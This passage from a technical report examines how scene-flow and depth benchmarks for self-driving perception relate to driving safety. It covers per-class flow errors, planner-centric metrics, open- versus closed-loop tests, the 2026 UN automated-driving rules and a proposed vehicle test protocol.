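The sum covers the $n$ speed steps that contain any points, except the slowest, which is scored separately as stationary. A perfect method scores 0, one that predicts no motion scores 1, and one that predicts exactly the opposite of every motion scores 2. An error of 0.5 m/s adds 0.025 for a car moving at 20 m/s, but 1 for a pedestrian moving at 0.5 m/s.

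This greatly changed how the methods compared. Khatri and colleagues built a simple method, TrackFlow, that detects objects in each scan, links the detections over time and moves every point along with its object. On the usual score, it beat the next best method, ZeroFlow XL 5x, by 1.5 mm. On the new score, it captured about 60% of pedestrians' motion, while ZeroFlow XL 5x captured less than 20% and no other method they tested captured half.

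TrackFlow had a built-in advantage because the ground truth also comes from boxes. Human annotators draw a box around each object, and the labels treat every point inside as moving rigidly with it. A perfect detector would therefore get a perfect score even though it ignored swinging arms and legs.

A second experiment showed that a standard detection score is a poor guide to how well a detector works for this use. When Khatri and colleagues replaced TrackFlow's detector with one whose average precision was only 2% lower, the error on pedestrians rose from 0.397 to 0.621. The second detector missed more pedestrians, and TrackFlow assigned zero motion to each missed pedestrian.

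They concluded that training methods should give rare classes more weight. But the 2024 Argoverse 2 challenge used the new score, and the winner of its supervised track, Flow4D, halved TrackFlow's average error through a better network design, without any special treatment of rare classes. Giving rare classes more weight is therefore not the only way to improve a score that counts pedestrians.

Argoverse's *AV2 2026 Scene Flow Challenge Announcement* (2026) keeps the same scoring, extends the range to 70 m and adds other datasets. Its page still carries the caption that existing methods fail to capture pedestrian motion, which now overstates the failure of the best methods at short range. The table gives errors within 35 m of the car on Argoverse 2's test scans. The TrackFlow figures come from Khatri and colleagues, and the others from *RVLoss* (Wang, Nan and colleagues, 2026).

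| Method | Trained on human labels | Cars | Other vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists and other wheeled users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackFlow | Yes | 0.182 | 0.313 | 0.397 | 0.258 |
| DeltaFlow | Yes | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.122 | 0.075 |
| VoteFlow | No | 0.226 | 0.301 | 0.383 | 0.252 |
| DeFlow with RVLoss | No | 0.160 | 0.254 | 0.391 | 0.218 |
| DeltaFlow with RVLoss | No | 0.116 | 0.154 | 0.242 | 0.141 |

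DeltaFlow's error on pedestrians is 69% lower than TrackFlow's. The best method in the table trained without human labels still has twice as much error on pedestrians as on cars. The training method RVLoss assumes that each cluster of points moves as a rigid body, which suits cars better than people. Compared with VoteFlow, DeFlow with RVLoss has 29% lower error on cars but slightly higher error on pedestrians, a difference that a single average would hide.

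Performance also dropped on other vehicles' sensors. Wang and colleagues trained DeltaFlow with RVLoss on Argoverse 2 alone. Its average error was 0.163 on that dataset and 0.272 over all five datasets, which implies about 0.30 on the other four. The error on nuScenes was nearly twice as high as on Argoverse 2 or Waymo, and they suspect the cause is the sparser scans from nuScenes' single 32-beam scanner. The error was also high on TruckScenes, which was recorded mainly on highways from a truck with several 64-beam scanners, so sparse scans can't be the only cause.

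### Do better perception scores lead to better driving?

Even when a benchmark scores pedestrians and cars separately, it gives a pedestrian on the far pavement the same weight as one directly in front of the car. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) weights errors by how much they would change the car's behaviour, though for 3D object detection rather than optical flow or depth.

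They trained a planner, a network that takes a map and the objects detected over the last two seconds and predicts where the car will drive. For each quarter of a second over about four seconds, it gives a probability to every 30 cm square of ground nearby. They ran it once with the true objects and once with a detector's output, and added up the difference between the two predictions:

$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\text{times}} \; \sum_{\text{squares}} P \ln\frac{P}{Q},$$

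where $P$ is the probability given the true objects and $Q$ the probability given the detected ones. Take one moment and only two options, driving on or stopping. With the true objects, the planner gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the detector invents a car in the lane ahead and the probabilities flip to 0.1 and 0.9, the difference is 1.76. If it invents a pedestrian on the pavement and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, the difference is 0.002. A score that just counts mistakes would register one false object in each case.

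When Philion and colleagues deleted cars from the true objects, PKL rose more for near and fast cars than for distant and slow ones. The nuScenes detection score, the dataset's standard metric, hardly differed between these cases. Philion and colleagues also showed people two sets of artificial errors in the same scene and asked which was more dangerous, using only pairs that the two scores ranked differently. Over 75 scenes and 730 responses, people agreed with PKL's ranking 79% of the time.

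This is evidence about people's judgement of danger, since no car used the detections to drive. Philion and colleagues also doubted that all the participants, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, understood the task. The planner was rough, and its most likely position was on average 1.27 m from the real one. According to *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), scores from such methods can be compared only if they come from the same planner, so two carmakers with different planners couldn't use them to compare their perception.

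More recent work measures driving itself, in simulation. In an open-loop test, researchers compare the path a system proposes with a recorded drive, and the proposed path has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the system drives a simulated car, so an early mistake affects what follows.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares open-loop and closed-loop scores for eight driving systems. The average distance between the proposed and recorded paths had a correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score. The negative sign is expected, since a smaller error should go with better driving. But with only eight systems, a correlation of that size can easily be chance, and the result can't rule out a moderate relation either. A combined score that includes collisions, staying on the road and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop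 score.

The part that measures progress along the route was the best predictor, at 0.83. The collision part reached only 0.45, because most systems already scored near the maximum. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of one driving network and found a similar result for progress, but versions with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop. This may be because the other cars in the open-loop test replay their recorded movements and never react.

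The result therefore depends on which score a researcher picks, and even a score with "collision" in its name can be misleading. These experiments score whole driving systems, and none varies flow or depth while keeping the rest of the system fixed, so they can't show how many crashes a lower Fl-all or AbsRel would prevent.

For depth, the firmest evidence concerns the detection of other cars, a step before driving. In the pseudo-lidar study by Simonelli and colleagues, supplying the true distances more than doubled one detector's average precision. To make driving safer, an improvement in depth has to carry through detection, planning and control. If three successive links each had a correlation of 0.8, and the deviations at each link were unrelated, the correlation between the first and last quantities would be only $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$.

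### What safety rules ask of test data

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a Global Technical Regulation, which countries are expected to work into their own law, and a UN Regulation for approving vehicles. The United Nations (2026) sent the UN Regulation to member countries on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It was therefore not yet in force in December 2026.

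Neither text works like a benchmark. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a safety case, and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, and notes that the draft sets no single performance figure. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told a March 2026 session that the rules depend more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

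The rules set conditions on test data, including an extra one for rendered data. UN News reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet credibility criteria. The European Union's approval rules for automated vehicles set criteria for judging validation results from simulation, and the UN regulation on driver assistance, where a human stays responsible, has an appendix on the same subject (both on EUR-Lex). A carmaker that wanted to use errors on rendered streets as evidence would presumably have to show that its own network makes similar errors on real ones, which a low EPE on Sintel does not show.

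Two industry standards cover the development work, and neither sets a pass mark on a public benchmark. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but can't handle the situation. Manufacturers are expected to search for situations that trigger such failures, including ones they haven't yet thought of, and to set and justify their own acceptance criteria. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and covers the data sets as well as the models.

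A KITTI score could still go into a safety case as evidence for a narrow claim, such as that a network's disparities are within 3 pixels at 98% of the points a laser measured, in daylight, on streets around Karlsruhe, with KITTI's cameras. The safety case needs a broader claim, such as that the car notices a pedestrian early enough to stop, wherever and whenever it is allowed to drive. The score doesn't cover pedestrians' motion, rain, the car's own cameras or its braking, so nearly all of the argument would have to come from other tests.

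In comments to the US road-safety agency, Consumer Reports (2026) criticised the draft's lack of a pass mark, objecting that it uses the safety of a "competent and careful human driver" as its standard without objective criteria for measuring it. It wants independent checks so that manufacturers' safety cases don't go unreviewed. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 US adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for self-driving vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one.

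A fixed vision test would make it possible to compare manufacturers, but it would also encourage them to tune their networks for it. If the test images came from a few known streets, a network could improve on those images while getting worse on others. This happened to RAFT when the last stage of fine-tuning improved its results on KITTI but worsened them on three other datasets. A regulator would need to keep the images secret and replace them often.

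### A test protocol for one vehicle

The evidence so far suggests a way to test a flow or depth network for a particular car. The first step, before anyone looks at the test data, is to fix the settings, including the network's weights, the image size, the way large images are cut up, and the number of refinement steps. These settings can change the error substantially. UniDepth's error on KITTI, for example, more than doubled when the image size changed. For depth, the team should also not fit the predictions to the laser measurements.

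The test drives should take place in cities that supplied none of the training images. Keeping training and test streets 200 m apart did not remove the gap in the pseudo-lidar study. The drives should use the production car's cameras at their real height, and should include braking, bumps and a full boot, which all change the camera's tilt. A network that will go into several car models needs a separate test on each, since moving a camera by about 0.7 m nearly halved a detector's precision in simulation.

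Depth results should be in metres and separate for each range of distances. To keep a distance estimate from being more than 10% too long, the disparity may be too low by at most

$$\Delta d = \frac{fB}{Z}\cdot\frac{0.1}{1.1}.$$

With KITTI's cameras, that is 1.15 pixels at 30 m and 0.69 pixels at 50 m, which is less than a quarter of KITTI's threshold. The reference measurements have to be more accurate than that, so the test needs careful calibration and an error estimate for each point, like the ones HD1K provides.

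Results should also be reported separately for cars, pedestrians, cyclists and small objects on the road. For flow, Khatri and colleagues' division by speed must be adapted for images, because the car's own movement shifts everything in the picture, whereas lidar methods usually remove that movement first.

A car is travelling at 50 km/h, and a pedestrian 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side is walking towards the lane at 1.4 m/s. The car's movement alone would shift the pedestrian 7.8 pixels outwards in the next frame, but walking shifts them 5.3 pixels back, so they move only about 2.5 pixels sideways in the image. Objects on a collision course often stay almost still in the image like this. A network that gives the pedestrian the same motion as a parked car beside them is wrong by 5.3 pixels. Dividing that by the 5.3 pixels caused by walking gives an error of 1, the same as for a lidar method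 that misses the motion completely.

Obstacle errors need their own count, with missed obstacles and false detections listed separately, as in the Heidelberg test by Schilling and colleagues. Even if a network has no failures in $n$ independent scenes, its true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). So 200 scenes without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 1.5%, and it takes about 3,000 to show that it is probably below 0.1%. Consecutive frames of one drive are not independent scenes.

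The test should use images of real bad weather, because artificial fog was a poor guide to real fog in the segmentation study, and the flow suites give conflicting results about which networks are robust. Laser depth measurements are less accurate in heavy rain and fog, so the team could measure distances to fixed objects on a dry day and reuse them in the rain. For flow, the team could extend the lighting test in FlowFactor by filming a street from a parked car at night or in the rain. This needs less hand labelling, because the true motion of every building, kerb and parked vehicle is zero. It doesn't test moving objects, for which people would still have to mark points by hand.

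A team can run its planner twice on each scene, once with true depths and once with estimated depths, and examine the scenes where the plans differ most. Running the planner in a closed-loop simulator with several depth networks would show whether the network with the lowest depth error also leads to the best driving.

### The case for public benchmarks

All this is expensive, and most published networks will never go into a car. A public benchmark costs almost nothing to run, and everyone uses the same images and scoring rules. The alternatives are worse for comparing methods. Philion and colleagues point out that real drives vary each time and take a very large number of miles to reveal rare failures, and that simulators give biased estimates. Planner-based scores depend on one company's software.

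General scores also reflect large differences in quality. When Philion and colleagues added growing errors to the true objects, including wrong positions, headings and sizes as well as missed and invented objects, the standard detection score and PKL both got worse. For flow, the studies by Bauer and colleagues and by Reijalt and colleagues support dropping a network that scores far behind the leaders, but give only weak grounds for choosing one with a small lead.

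The screening score has to match how the carmaker will use the network, because fine-tuning can reverse a ranking, as it did for RAFT-Stereo and IGEV++. A team that plans to train on its own labelled road images could drop the better network if it screened on zero-shot scores, as could a team without such labels if it screened on fine-tuned leaderboard scores. Screening on several datasets is also safer, since a cut-off on KITTI alone would favour networks that suit KITTI's long motions and wide images. Networks that do well on most of the datasets can then go through the expensive tests.
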